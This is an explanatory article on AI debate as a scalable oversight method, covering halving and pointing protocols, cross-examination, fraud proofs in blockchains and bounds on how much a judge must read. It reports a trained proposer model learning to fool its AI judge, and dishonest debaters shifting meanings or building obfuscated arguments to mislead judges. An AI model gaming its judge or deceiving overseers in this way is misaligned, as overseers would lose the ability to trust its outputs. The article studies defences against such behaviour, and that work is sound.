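# How many rounds it takes to locate a disputed step in a long AI argument

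## The setting: a long argument, two debaters and a judge with little time

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems whose work is too long or too difficult for a person to check unaided. Two AI systems argue over an answer, and a person, or a model standing in for one, decides which is right. Suppose an AI system carries out a social science study and concludes that a job-training programme raised wages. Its argument has 1,000 steps. Some settle which records to use and what to assume about people who left the programme early, and several hundred more are calculations that build on those choices. A second AI system says the conclusion is wrong. The person judging the debate can carefully check perhaps five steps.

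Five steps picked at random would include a single faulty one about once in 200 attempts. Reading everything is no better. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) uses a study of this kind as its main example because it contains many decisions with several defensible options and many unwritten rules, such as not computing hundreds of subgroup statistics and then reporting the most surprising one. Even an expert would struggle to judge the finished study as a whole. However, the second AI system may have the information needed to locate the fault, and debate is a way to get that information from it.

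### Debate as first proposed

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game in which two debaters see a question and each state an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the debater who gave the most true and useful information. Developers would train the debaters by self-play, the method behind the strongest Go programs, so that each learns against an opponent of about its own strength.

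The game is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one debater gains, the other loses. A debater that lets a false statement pass misses a chance to win, so each has a reason to search the other's argument for errors and show the judge the worst one. The rules don't force either debater to lie, because debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether the claim holds in a given setting.

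The judge can be much weaker than the debaters because the judge never has to work out the answer. An amateur cannot tell a Go master which move to play, but can count the score when the game ends. Irving and colleagues imagine a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics that the judge has never studied. One debater says that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8, on page 1729. The other replies that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem and a definition. The judge may not know what most of these words mean, so the debaters keep narrowing the disagreement until they reach one inference simple enough to check. The judge leaves the rest of the proof unread because an opponent with every reason to attack it did not. The objecting debater also accepted everything before the lemma by calling it the *first* mistake, so it cannot switch to an earlier page if its objection fails.

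In an idealised version, with debaters of unlimited computing power and an efficient algorithm as judge, perfect play settles every question in the class PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. The experimental evidence in 2018 was much more limited. Irving and colleagues trained an image classifier to recognise handwritten digits from six pixels, and it was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. They then had an honest debater and a lying one take turns choosing the pixels. The honest debater won 88.9% of the games when the liar had to name its false digit in advance, and 74.4% when the liar could change its answer during the game.

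Developers have since trained language models this way. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Brown-Cohen and Kenton, 2026) describes work at Google DeepMind in which one model proposes a solution to a competition mathematics problem, a second criticizes it, and a third acts as judge. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model supplies the rewards.) Without an opponent, the proposing model learned to fool the judge, and its rewards kept rising while its true accuracy peaked early and then fell. With an opponent, accuracy reached a higher peak, stayed there, and closed about 45% of the gap to training on the known answers. After training, the developers keep only the proposer's first answer, since the rest of the debate is there to make the reward more accurate.

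### The parts of an argument and the players

A *step* is one inference, calculation or judgement in an argument, which a reader can check from the earlier items it cites. In the wage study, "drop the 212 people with no recorded income" is a step, and so is each division in the final table. The *state* at a given point is everything that later steps rely on. After step 500, it might consist of a cleaned table of records, the assumptions made so far and four intermediate estimates. The state excludes anything later steps don't use, so it can be far shorter than the steps that produced it. It can also be too long for anyone to want to read if the cleaned table is large.

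The *defender* is the debater who puts forward the argument, and the *challenger* is the one who says it contains an error. In the theory papers these are usually prover A and prover B, or Alice and Bob. The *judge* decides the dispute and is slower and less capable than the debaters. The judge is usually a person, but Irving and colleagues expected human time to run short and suggested training a model to predict human verdicts.

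A *round* is one message from the defender and one reply from the challenger. A *ruling* is one decision by the judge on the content of the argument. When the challenger says "the error is in the second half", the judge has not yet made a ruling, so a debate can go through many rounds and end in a single ruling.

*Query* has two meanings in the literature, which lead to very different query counts. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) uses the word for one question put to human judgement, such as whether a particular study has a clear methodological flaw. Counted this way, the judge in the basic protocols needs only a fixed number of queries, however long the argument. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) uses it for one bit that the judge reads from the input or the debate transcript. A problem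 with a million bits of input then needs about 20 queries. The results are consistent because most of those 20 bits give the location of the disputed step, and the judge still makes only one decision about what is written there.

The number 20 comes from the base-2 logarithm, written log2(T), which is the number of times one can halve T before reaching 1. Starting from 1,000, it takes about ten halvings (500, 250, 125, about 63, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1). A million takes about 20, since 20 twos multiplied together make 1,048,576. Doubling the length of an argument adds one halving. The halving protocol therefore takes about log2(T) rounds. In each round, the defender states the middle state and the challenger picks the half with the error, until one step is left.

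### Holding a debater to what it meant

Narrowing a dispute works only if the claims keep the same meaning throughout. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes trials in which people debated tricky physics questions in front of judges who did not know the subject. With only 250 characters for a whole argument, debaters could not define their terms precisely. The dishonest debater took advantage of this by claiming to have meant one thing when challenged on one part of the argument and something else when challenged on another.

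The remedy was *cross-examination*, which Barnes and Christiano describe in *Debate update*. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the organisers save a copy of that debater. The opponent can later ask the copy clarifying questions and quote its answers to the judge. The copy does not know which part of the argument the debate went on to examine. This is easy to arrange with language models because, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out, one can query the same model again with the earlier messages of the debate removed from its context. More generally, cross-examination means questioning separate copies of a debater that cannot communicate, so that inconsistent answers show up.

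Barnes and colleagues illustrate this with prime numbers. The defender claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). It supports the claim with two counts, three primes up to 5 and two primes "between 5 and 10". The word "between" is ambiguous. If the range includes 5, it does contain two primes, but adding the two counts counts 5 twice. If the range excludes 5, the counts can be added, but the second count is wrong because the range contains only one prime, 7. A defender who can wait for the challenge will pick whichever reading answers it. A saved copy cannot, because it doesn't know whether the challenger will attack the second count or the addition. In the example, the copy answers that "between" means greater than 5 and at most 10, so the challenger disputes the second count and wins. If the copy had included 5, the challenger would have disputed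 the addition instead. If different copies give different answers, the challenger shows the judge the contradiction.

The questioning happens outside the main debate, so it takes almost none of the judge's time. There is little evidence that it works with people, partly because people can't be copied. Barnes and colleagues had to design substitute rules, such as replaying the debate from an earlier round when a debater changes what they mean, and they report only that the mechanism looked promising in several practical examples.

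### Rounds, reading and rulings

Saying that a dispute over 1,000 steps takes "about ten" is incomplete without a unit, because the number of rounds, the amount of text read and the number of rulings can vary independently. In the human experiments of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), for example, each debater had three turns of at most 100 words, and the participant then chose between two statements. Each debate therefore took three rounds, up to 600 words of reading and one ruling, although these debates were about whole claims and did not narrow down to a step.

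Each round adds delay. The challenger cannot choose a half until the defender has stated the middle, and the defender cannot state the next middle until the challenger has chosen, so the rounds cannot run in parallel, even with more hardware. The delay may be small if both debaters are models and the judge waits until the end. It grows quickly if a person has to act between rounds, and in training it recurs in each of a great many debates.

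Barnes and colleagues gave their judges at most ten minutes to read a debate and decide, and wanted them to be right more than 90% of the time. Irving and colleagues worried about a debate of 100 statements in which the judge can follow only three at a time. How much a judge must read depends on the length of the messages and how many of them the judge must open, and the number of rounds determines neither. Ten rounds are quick to read if each contains a one-line state, but not if each contains a large table. A defender could also write out a million steps in one message, and the judge might look at only one of them.

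Each ruling is a chance for the judge to be wrong. In the experiments of Carro and colleagues, reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, which still left more than four verdicts in ten wrong. These were laypeople judging unfamiliar science and technology, and the design made about half of them start from a false belief, so the result is weak evidence of how often a person would misjudge one small step. It does show that human verdicts can't be treated as free of error. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, analyse a person who questions a single model, with no opposing debater. They find that each extra check makes it harder for a false claim to get through but also gives a true claim another chance to fail. With a fixed budget of effort, more checks also mean less care for each. A protocol with ten rounds and one ruling therefore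 gives the judge fewer chances to err than one with ten rounds and ten rulings, even though the number of rounds grows logarithmically in both.

### What a logarithmic count assumes

Whether the number of rounds can stay small depends first on whether the argument splits into steps that someone can check from the items each step cites. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) require the debaters to write out their reasoning in a form that people could judge correct through careful analysis, even if that analysis were very long. But Barnes and Christiano note that an expert may rightly trust an intuition built on long experience and still be unable to turn it into an explicit argument that a layperson could verify.

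The challenger must be able to tell where the error lies, not just that there is one. If it picks the wrong half of the argument, there may be no error there to find. The 2026 analysis by Brown-Cohen and colleagues guarantees this ability by assuming that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Real debaters have limits, and they can meet an *obfuscated argument*, one that is known to be wrong, though neither debater can say which step is wrong.

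Finally, the judge must be able to rule on the one remaining step, seeing only that step and what it cites. Formal work on debate usually models human judgement as an oracle, something that answers any question, and, as Zhang and colleagues observe, treats its answers as correct by definition. But a person asked whether the wage study could fairly drop 212 people has to understand the question first, and may judge it wrongly.

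## Halving the argument until one step is left

When an argument breaks into checkable steps, a challenger can lead the judge to a wrong step by repeatedly halving the argument. Complexity theorists have long used this method to study what computers can do with limited memory, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) built a debate protocol on it. They prove that the protocol works for any computation of T steps, including one that consults human judgement, as long as people would always give the same answer to the same question.

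### The moves

Everyone knows the starting state and the instruction for each step. The defender announces a final state, and the challenger says it is wrong.

The defender then gives the middle state, the one reached after half of the steps. This splits its claim into two smaller claims, that the first half of the steps leads from the start to the middle state and that the second half leads from the middle state to the end. The challenger says which of the two is false. The dispute is then limited to that half, and the other half is not considered again. In the next round, the defender gives the middle state of the remaining half.

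After log2(T) rounds, one step remains, with a state before it and a state after it. The judge checks that step. If it is right the defender wins, and if it is wrong the challenger wins. (The printed list of moves has two cases the wrong way round, so that the debate would continue in the half the challenger did *not* accuse. The proof in the same paper uses the rule given here.)

### Sixteen steps with one error

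Take an argument that consists of sixteen sums, starting from 3. The state is simply the running total.

| Step | Operation | Defender's total | Correct total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | add 5 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | double | 16 | 16 |
| 3 | subtract 4 | 12 | 12 |
| 4 | add 9 | 21 | 21 |
| 5 | double | 42 | 42 |
| 6 | subtract 7 | 35 | 35 |
| 7 | add 6 | 41 | 41 |
| 8 | subtract 11 | 30 | 30 |
| 9 | add 14 | 44 | 44 |
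| 10 | halve | 22 | 22 |
| 11 | multiply by 3 | **76** | **66** |
| 12 | subtract 8 | 68 | 58 |
| 13 | add 13 | 81 | 71 |
| 14 | subtract 20 | 61 | 51 |
| 15 | double | 122 | 102 |
| 16 | add 5 | 127 | 107 |

The defender announces 127. The challenger has done the sums itself, got 107, and objects.

In round 1, the defender gives 30 as the total after step 8. The challenger also has 30, so it accuses the second half, steps 9 to 16. In round 2, the defender gives 68 as the total after step 12. The challenger has 58, so it accuses steps 9 to 12. In round 3, the defender gives 22 as the total after step 10, which is correct, and the challenger accuses steps 11 and 12. In round 4, the defender gives 76 as the total after step 11, and the challenger accuses step 11.

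The judge now checks only one of the sixteen steps, the claim that 22 times 3 is 76, and rules that it is wrong.

To avoid being caught, the defender could have given the correct total, 58, in round 2, so that steps 9 to 12 were sound. But it would then have had to get from 58 to 127 in the last four steps, and the correct operations lead to 107. The challenger would have disputed those steps, and the debate would have ended at a different false sum.

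### Why the last step must be wrong

A state is *true* if the correct steps lead to it from the start, and *false* otherwise. If the defender's conclusion is wrong, the dispute begins at a true state and ends at a false one.

If the middle state is false, the first half of the argument runs from a true state to a false one. If it is true, the second half does. An honest challenger accuses that half, so in every round the disputed part still begins at a true state and ends at a false one. When one step remains, it also leads from a true state to a false one. No correct step can do that, so the judge will find it wrong.

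If the conclusion is right, an honest defender states the true middle each time. Both halves are then correct, so whichever one a dishonest challenger accuses, the step that remains at the end will pass. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the honest side can always win, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

Halving an argument works whenever the first state is true and the last is false, because somewhere in the sequence a true state must be followed immediately by a false one. The proof therefore allows for several errors, and for true states after an error. People usually learn binary search on a sorted list, where a single point separates two kinds of item, but halving an argument doesn't need that ordering.

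For example, suppose the defender also makes mistakes at steps 6 and 8, and these two cancel. The totals after steps 6 and 7 are false, those after steps 8 to 10 are true, and those from step 11 on are false. Because the total after step 8 is true, the debate goes to the second half and ends at step 11. Nobody looks at steps 6 and 8. The judge doesn't learn how many errors the argument contains or where the first one is, but one wrong step is enough to decide the debate.

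### Errors that cancel and errors that do not matter

Errors can also cancel out before the end. Suppose the defender in the table makes a second mistake at step 14 and writes that 81 minus 20 is 51. Its totals are correct from then on, and it announces the right answer, 107, even though two of its steps are wrong.

If the challenger objects anyway, a defender that reads out its own working will give 68 as the total after step 12 and lose, because the correct steps don't lead from 30 to 68. If it redoes the sums and gives 58, it will win. Losing therefore shows that the defender said something false during the debate, but not that the conclusion is false. The guarantee for true conclusions covers only a defender that can produce the true states.

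Cancelling errors can also mislead the challenger. In the example where the mistakes at steps 6 and 8 cancel and there is another at step 11, a challenger who notices the mistake at step 6 might accuse the first half because it contains an error. But the claim then in dispute is that the first eight steps lead from 3 to 30, which is true. The defender can win by stating correct totals from then on, even though the mistake at step 11 makes its conclusion false. The challenger therefore has to check whether the end of a stretch follows from its beginning, not just whether the stretch contains an error.

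Some errors make no difference to the conclusion. In the wage study, the defender may miscalculate an average for one age group that no later step uses. That average never enters the state, so the challenger cannot steer the debate to it. Anyone who wants the average checked too must include it in the final state, so that the defender has to defend it along with the conclusion about wages.

### Who chooses the half

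In the protocol above, the challenger chooses which half to dispute, and the judge rules only once. The judge doesn't need to check the challenger's choices because each one requires a concession. A challenger who disputes the second half accepts the middle state, and one who disputes the first half drops every objection to the second.

*Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2025) uses the same rule for a task that has no time order. A weak computer wants the sum of a huge list of numbers but can look up only a few of them. One powerful helper states the total and the totals of the list's two halves. A second helper names a half whose total is false, and they repeat this inside that half until one number remains, and the weak computer looks it up. If the total is false, at least one of the half-totals is false too, so an honest second helper can always name a false half. A list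 of about a million numbers takes 20 rounds. The helpers then swap roles, so the weak computer makes two lookups altogether.

Alternatively, both debaters can work through the whole argument and each report its middle state, while a referee compares the two. If the middle states match, the debaters first disagree in the second half, so the search moves there. If they differ, the search moves to the first half. In the example, 30 matches 30, 68 differs from 58, 22 matches 22, and 76 differs from 66. The referee then works out 22 times 3. This takes log2(T) comparisons and one ruling.

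The comparisons are mechanical, so a simple program can make them. *Proofs of Proof-of-Stake with Sublinear Complexity* (Agrawal, Neu and colleagues, 2022) describes a cryptocurrency wallet that does so when two sources give it conflicting histories of a ledger. The wallet finds the first point where the histories differ and examines the signatures there, without downloading either history in full.

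Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) explain in *Verde* that if two parties start from the same state and end in different ones, there must be some step that they enter with the same state and leave with different ones. At least one of them got that step wrong, and both may have. They also point out that if every party is dishonest, the referee will still accept one of the incorrect answers.

Mechanical comparison also requires honest parties to produce identical states, which is hard even for computers. Arun and colleagues want to settle disputes over whether a hired company trained a neural network as agreed. Computers round decimal numbers after each addition, so adding three numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result, and different graphics chips add in different orders. Two honest companies could therefore disagree, so Arun and colleagues wrote software that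 fixes the order. For a language model with a billion parameters, the software made the work take about 60% longer on one common chip.

There is no such fix for prose. Two careful analysts would describe the state of the wage study after step 500 in different words. They might have made different but defensible choices about the people with no recorded income. A word-for-word comparison would show a difference at the first of these choices, even if neither analyst had made a mistake. Someone would have to judge whether the two paragraphs mean the same thing and whether the difference matters.

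The judge could also choose the half by ruling in each round on whether the middle state is correct. This takes log2(T) rulings, and the early ones cover many steps. To decide whether 30 is the right total after eight steps, the judge has to do all eight. The next rulings cover four steps, two steps and one step, so the judge does fifteen of the sixteen steps in total. In the wage study, the first ruling would be on whether a cleaned table and four intermediate estimates are correct, and these rest on 500 steps. That is nearly as hard as the original question, which the judge could not answer unaided. The debaters could argue about it, but the judge would still have to settle a dispute over 500 steps that nobody had narrowed down.

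Letting the judge choose which half to search next makes sense if the judge can quickly test the middle state. A programmer who wants to know which of 1,000 changes broke a program can run the version from halfway through and see whether it works. Half-finished arguments can seldom be tested this way.

### The size of the state

Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that, up to constant factors, the judge's work grows as S log T and an honest debater's as T log T, where S is the size of the state that the defender sends in each round.

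The judge's figure comes from reading about log2(T) middle states of size S, checking that each is well formed, and checking one step. In practice a person could probably read less. If the argument is false and the challenger is honest, the challenger's choices guarantee that the one step left is wrong, and the judge needs only the states on either side of that step to see the error. A program could keep track of which states those are.

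The debaters' total computation is close to what it takes to do the task once. The defender runs the computation and saves the states. The challenger reruns the disputed stretch in each round, and because each stretch is half as long as the last, the reruns total less than 2T steps. The extra factor of log T comes from keeping track of a position in the formal model of a computer, rather than from the number of rounds. Writing down one of T positions in that model takes about log2(T) bits. The low total is the main advance over the debate theory of 2018, in which an honest debater might have needed an astronomical amount of computation to win.

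When saving every state would take too much storage, the debaters have to recompute some of them. Arun and colleagues suggest saving 20 states during the original run, then rerunning only the disputed twentieth and saving 20 more states within it, and so on. The reruns add less than 6% to the original work. Arun and colleagues also drop binary search because, with fewer than 100 saved states, it is quicker to send short codes for all of them at once and let the referee find the first difference.

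A computer program has a ready-made state, the contents of its memory and registers, but a prose argument has no equivalent. A sentence on page 40 may rely on a definition from page 2, a caveat from page 11 and an assumption that nobody wrote down. The defender has to gather all of this into a statement of where the argument stands, and the protocol penalises mistakes in that statement. If the defender leaves out an assumption that step 700 needs, step 700 no longer follows from the statement and any steps in between, and the challenger can steer the debate there. If the defender adds an assumption that no earlier step supports, the first half of the argument no longer establishes the statement.

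The protocol cannot make the state short, however. The conclusion of a literature review may depend on nearly everything before it, so that S is almost as large as the review. Suppose that an argument of 1,000 steps runs to 30,000 words, and that each middle state takes 10,000 words to write out. Ten rounds then produce 100,000 words of states, more than three times the length of the argument. A judge who had to read them all would do better to read the argument. (The pointing protocol, in which the defender writes out every step and the challenger names a wrong one, avoids sending states altogether.)

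### From hired computers to blockchains

The version in which a referee compares two middle states comes from research on outsourced computing. In *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers*, Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011) consider a client with a weak computer who pays several companies to run the same program. If the answers differ, the client identifies the correct one in a logarithmic number of rounds, as long as at least one company is honest. The researchers built a prototype for ordinary Windows programs and tested it on commercial cloud servers. The journal version, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), describes the method as practical for both the client and the servers. The idea of a weak judge with two competing experts, one of them honest, dates back to work by Uriel Feige and others in the 1980s and 1990s.

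The method is mainly used in blockchains. A blockchain such as Ethereum is a public ledger maintained by many computers, each of which repeats every calculation. This makes the results reliable without users having to trust any single computer, but it also means the network can calculate no more than one modest machine. Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017), in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*, proposed that one party do a long computation elsewhere and post only the result. If another party objects, the two play a "verification game" that narrows the dispute round by round, while the network enforces the rules and carries out one very small calculation at the end.

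Arbitrum, a service that processes transactions outside Ethereum and reports the results to it, settles disputes this way. Alvarez, Arneson and colleagues (*BoLD*, 2024) designed its current protocol, BoLD, to stop dishonest parties from dragging disputes out. The protocol has run on Ethereum since 12 February 2025, according to *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025). Arbitrum's *Overview of BoLD* explains that the parties first narrow their disagreement to one block of transactions, then narrow it within that block to a single instruction, which Ethereum can check itself.

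These systems show that halving works between parties who don't trust each other and have money at stake. But they handle only computations in which each step has exactly one correct result, and Teutsch and Reitwießner assume that the judges always rule correctly. That assumption is safer when a network executes one instruction than when a person judges a step in the wage study.

### Stopping a party from changing its story

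The full state of a large computation can take up gigabytes, so the parties in these disputes send *hashes* instead. A hash function turns any file into a short code, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same code. If two hashes match, the referee can assume the states match too.

The last step still requires the referee to look inside a state, but only at the few memory cells that one instruction uses. To make this possible, a party hashes each memory cell, then keeps hashing the results in pairs until a single hash remains. This structure is called a Merkle tree. To prove what one cell contains, the party reveals the cell and one neighbouring hash from each level, which is 20 hashes for a memory of a million cells. Nehab and Teixeira (2022), in *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments*, calculate that the referee's work then grows as log T plus log S, compared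 with S log T for the judge in the debate protocol, so even a very large state adds little to the referee's work.

Hashing also commits a party to what it said earlier, but a party that submits only a hash of its final state can still make up the states in between as it goes along. A liar who does this still loses to one competent opponent, as the defender's attempted dodge in round 2 showed. When many parties take part, however, a saboteur can submit the correct final state, give false middle states on purpose, and lose, so that the correct answer is rejected.

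Nehab and Teixeira prevent this by requiring each party to submit, before the search begins, one hash that covers its state after every step. The hash is the root of a Merkle tree built from those states. Whenever a party reveals a state during the search, it must prove that the state belongs to the tree. Nehab, Coutinho de Paula and Teixeira (2024) write in *Dave* that the players then "can no longer lie during bisection". It no longer matters who defends an answer, because every defender must give the same states. In a test on a computation of about ten billion instructions, one honest party using Nehab and Teixeira's protocol defeated 300 dishonest ones.

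Committing to the whole history also lets the referee find errors that later cancel, because such an error still changes every hash above it in the tree. The referee compares the two trees from the top, going left if the left branches differ and right otherwise, so it ends at the *earliest* step after which the two histories differ. When the defender reached 107 through two wrong steps, comparing only the final states would have missed both errors, but comparing histories leads the referee to step 11.

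A debater could do the same with prose by writing out its argument and submitting a hash of the text before anyone objects. That would fix the words but not their meaning. The defender who claimed there are two primes "between 5 and 10" could have hashed that sentence and still chosen whichever reading it needed later. The closest thing to a commitment in prose is cross-examination of a saved copy of the debater. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define a version in which both debaters and the judge can question copies of either side, so a challenger can't freely change its story either.

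Cross-examination gives weaker protection than a hash. A hash proves that the defender had settled on a state before the search began, while a copy's answer shows only what the defender says when it doesn't know which half is under attack. Two copies of an honest model might answer a borderline question differently, which would look like lying, and two copies of a dishonest model might tell the same lie. A shared lie does less harm to the protocol because it commits the defender to a fixed false claim, and the challenger can keep halving until the judge sees the step where that claim fails.

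## Naming the faulty step outright

In the halving protocol, the defender gives one middle state per round and the challenger responds to it. If the defender can instead write out its whole argument at the start, the challenger can read it and name a wrong step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) prove that this pointing protocol needs only one round for any argument short enough to write out.

### The moves

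The defender writes out every step, with its result and the earlier items it cites. The challenger replies with the number of one step that it says is wrong. The judge reads that step and the items it cites, then decides whether the step follows from them. The defender wins if it does, and otherwise the challenger wins. This takes one round and one ruling, however long the argument is.

For the sixteen sums in the halving example, the defender writes out every total, from 8 to 127, and the challenger names step 11. The judge reads the total before that step (22), the instruction (multiply by 3) and the defender's result (76), and rules that the step is wrong.

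The judge checks a step against the items it cites as the defender wrote them, even if they are false. Step 12 subtracts 8 from 76 and gets 68. The true total is 58, but the subtraction is correct, so a challenger who named step 12 would lose. The challenger has to name the step that introduced the error, not a later step that relies on it.

If the conclusion is false, at least one step must be wrong given what it cites. Suppose every step were right given what it cites. Step 1 cites only the starting material, so its result would be true. Step 2 can cite only the starting material and step 1, so its result would also be true, and so on to the conclusion. But if the defender has made no mistakes, the judge will find nothing wrong in any step the challenger names.

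Faults of omission also occur at a specific step. In the wage study, the defender might never consider whether the people who left the programme early earned less than those who stayed. The argument contains no false statement about them, but at some point it goes from "the participants' recorded wages rose" to "the programme raised wages", and that step doesn't follow from the items cited for it.

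Brown-Cohen and colleagues classify pointing as a form of debate with cross-examination. Their definition of cross-examination grants two permissions, to question separate copies of a debater and to read only selected parts of the transcript, and pointing uses only the permission to read selectively. (In their 2026 paper, "cross-examination" means the pointing move itself, whether or not anyone questions a copy.)

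### What changes for the debaters

The defender no longer has to gather everything that matters into a state, because step 700 can cite a definition on page 2 directly. The judge's work therefore grows as *l* log T instead of S log T, where *l* is the length of a question put to a person, including whatever they must read to answer it. In the wage study, the state after step 500 includes a large cleaned table, but a step that divides one number by another cites only those two numbers.

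Pointing is also stricter about errors than halving. A defender that reached the right answer, 107, through two mistakes that cancelled out could avoid losing under halving by redoing the sums. Under pointing, it has already written 76 at step 11, so the challenger can win by naming that step. The challenger could also win by naming the miscalculated age-group average, which no later step uses. A loss therefore shows that the text contains an error, but it is weaker evidence that the conclusion is wrong.

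Whether this strictness helps depends on how careful the defender is. A defender that makes one harmless slip per 1,000 steps on average will make at least one in about 63% of 1,000-step arguments. Even if it is honest and its conclusion is correct, it would then lose most of its debates to a challenger who can find the slips. The challenger's task also becomes easier, because it only has to find one wrong step and doesn't have to work out whether the end of a long stretch follows from its beginning.

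Brown-Cohen and colleagues have in mind tasks such as drafting a legal contract. Companies and governments have lost millions over misplaced commas, so every passage matters, but developers can't pay experts to read an entire contract for each training example. With pointing, a human rater sees a small number of sentences, however long the contract, and the debaters predict what people would say about the rest. After training, no human is needed, and users can accept the defender's answer unless the challenger names a flaw.

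The method of reasoning doesn't need to be fixed in advance either. A researcher might ask only whether caffeine improves learning in college students. The defender would write a plan for reviewing the evidence, justify the plan, and carry it out. The challenger could then name any line in the justification or the review as faulty, such as a decision to leave out a study because of its methods.

### Counting the bits a judge reads

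Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2026) ask how little a judge can read and still decide correctly. They represent each yes-or-no question about an input of n bits as a function *f* whose value is 0 or 1. One debater argues for 0 and the other for 1, and they take turns writing messages. The judge then reads bits one at a time from the input or the messages, and can use each bit to decide where to look next. A protocol is valid if the debater on the right side can win whatever its opponent does.

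The *Debate Query Complexity* of *f*, written DQC(*f*), is the smallest number of bits that a judge can read and still decide every case correctly in some valid protocol. The length of the debate doesn't count, so the debaters can write as much as they like.

The upper limit comes from applying the pointing protocol to a circuit, which is a computation broken into very small steps called gates. Each gate turns two bits into one. An AND gate, for example, gives 1 only if both its inputs are 1. The defender, who argues that the answer is 0, writes down the output of every gate. The challenger then names a gate whose output does not follow from its inputs, or points to the final gate if the defender has written 1 there.

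The judge first reads the challenger's pointer. Picking out one gate from a circuit takes log2(size) bits, where the size is the number of gates. The judge then reads the output the defender wrote for that gate (one bit) and its two inputs (two bits). Everyone knows the circuit's layout, so the judge knows what kind of gate it is and where its inputs come from. This gives

DQC(*f*) ≤ log2(size) + 3.

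For a circuit of 1,024 gates, the judge reads 13 bits. Ten identify the gate to check, and three concern its content. Doubling the number of gates adds only one bit, which is needed to identify the gate.

For circuits made of AND and OR gates, the debaters can avoid writing out all the outputs. The debater who says the final AND gate gives 0 must believe that one of its inputs is 0, so it names that input. If that input comes from an OR gate, the opponent can object by naming an input of the OR gate that it believes is 1. They continue downwards until they reach a bit of the original input, which the judge looks up. The judge reads at most one bit more than the circuit's depth, the number of gates on its longest path. This works well for shallow circuits but badly for deep ones. With a million-bit input and a circuit of a trillion gates and depth of a million, the judge would read about a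 million bits this way but only 43 with pointing.

### Why fewer than log2(n) bits is too few

A judge who reads one bit at a time has only one possible place to read first. The value of that bit, 0 or 1, determines which of two places the judge reads second, and the first two bits determine which of four places the judge reads third. With three reads, there are therefore at most 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 places the judge might look, and with 19 reads there are at most 524,287.

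Some questions have answers that depend on every bit of the input. For example, changing any bit in a list of a million bits changes whether the list contains an odd number of 1s. The judge must be able to reach each of the million places, so at least 20 reads are necessary. In general, DQC(*f*) is greater than log2(n) for any *f* that depends on all n input bits.

Choosing places to read at random hardly helps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a judge who can flip coins and may be wrong up to a third of the time still needs at least log2(n) − 3 reads for an n-bit input, or about 17 for a million bits. In their proof, a liar argues exactly as an honest debater would if one particular bit were flipped. The messages are the same whichever debater is lying, so a judge who doesn't read that bit can't tell who is lying. With fewer than log2(n) − 3 reads, the judge can reach less than an eighth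 of the input bits for any given sequence of coin flips, and so is wrong in at least 7/16 of the cases the proof constructs.

Feigenbaum (1998), in *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms*, describes a seemingly much stronger earlier result by Anne Condon and others. They showed that a referee who flips about log n coins can judge any problem in PSPACE by reading a constant number of bits of the debate. That count excludes any bits of the input the referee reads. Coin flips replace the pointer, because the players encode their moves so that a few randomly chosen bits are enough to decide who won. These encodings build on a theorem about checking proofs at random, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that the theorem fails once a computation can consult a black box. Since they model human judgement as a black box, the constant doesn't carry over to a debate with a human judge.

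### Which problems need only a logarithmic number of bits

The main theorem of the 2026 paper shows that the problems a judge can decide by reading O(log n) bits, meaning at most some fixed multiple of log2(n), are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This class extends PSPACE by giving the computer a hint of moderate length, which can depend on the input's length but not its contents.

One half of the proof starts from the 2018 result that debate can settle any problem in PSPACE if the judge reads the whole debate and then runs an efficient algorithm on it. After the debate, the defender can write out that algorithm's computation gate by gate, and the challenger can name a gate where the defender's account is wrong. A new judge then checks only that gate. If the original judge's algorithm corresponds to a circuit of m gates, the new judge reads at most log2(m) + 3 bits.

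The other half shows that a small number of reads can't do more than this. A judge who reads at most *a* log2(n) bits can only ever reach about n^*a* places. The debaters can skip any round that the judge could never look at, even though later messages may depend on it. When a round is skipped, an honest debater imagines some reply from its opponent and continues as if it had received it. Skipping these rounds keeps the debate to a moderate length. A table of where the judge looks after each possible sequence of bits is also moderate in length and can serve as the hint.

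The first half of the proof works only if the judge is a program that the debaters can inspect. Nobody can write out a person's reasoning as a circuit, so the debaters can't replace a person who reads a long debate with one who checks a single gate. The open problems that Brown-Cohen and colleagues list include judges with unknown inner workings and human judgements used as black boxes. In the 2023 protocol, a whole human judgement counts as one step, which the judge still has to carry out.

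### Where the figure of 20 comes from

Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that an input of a million bits requires "only around 20 queries regardless of the computational complexity" of the problem. That figure is the lower bound, log2(1,000,000). The number of queries they prove sufficient depends on the size of the circuit the debaters argue about.

| Circuit size for n = 1,000,000 | Pointer (bits) | Content (bits) | Total |
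|---|---|---|---|
| n gates | 20 | 3 | 23 |
| n² gates | 40 | 3 | 43 |
| n³ gates | 60 | 3 | 63 |

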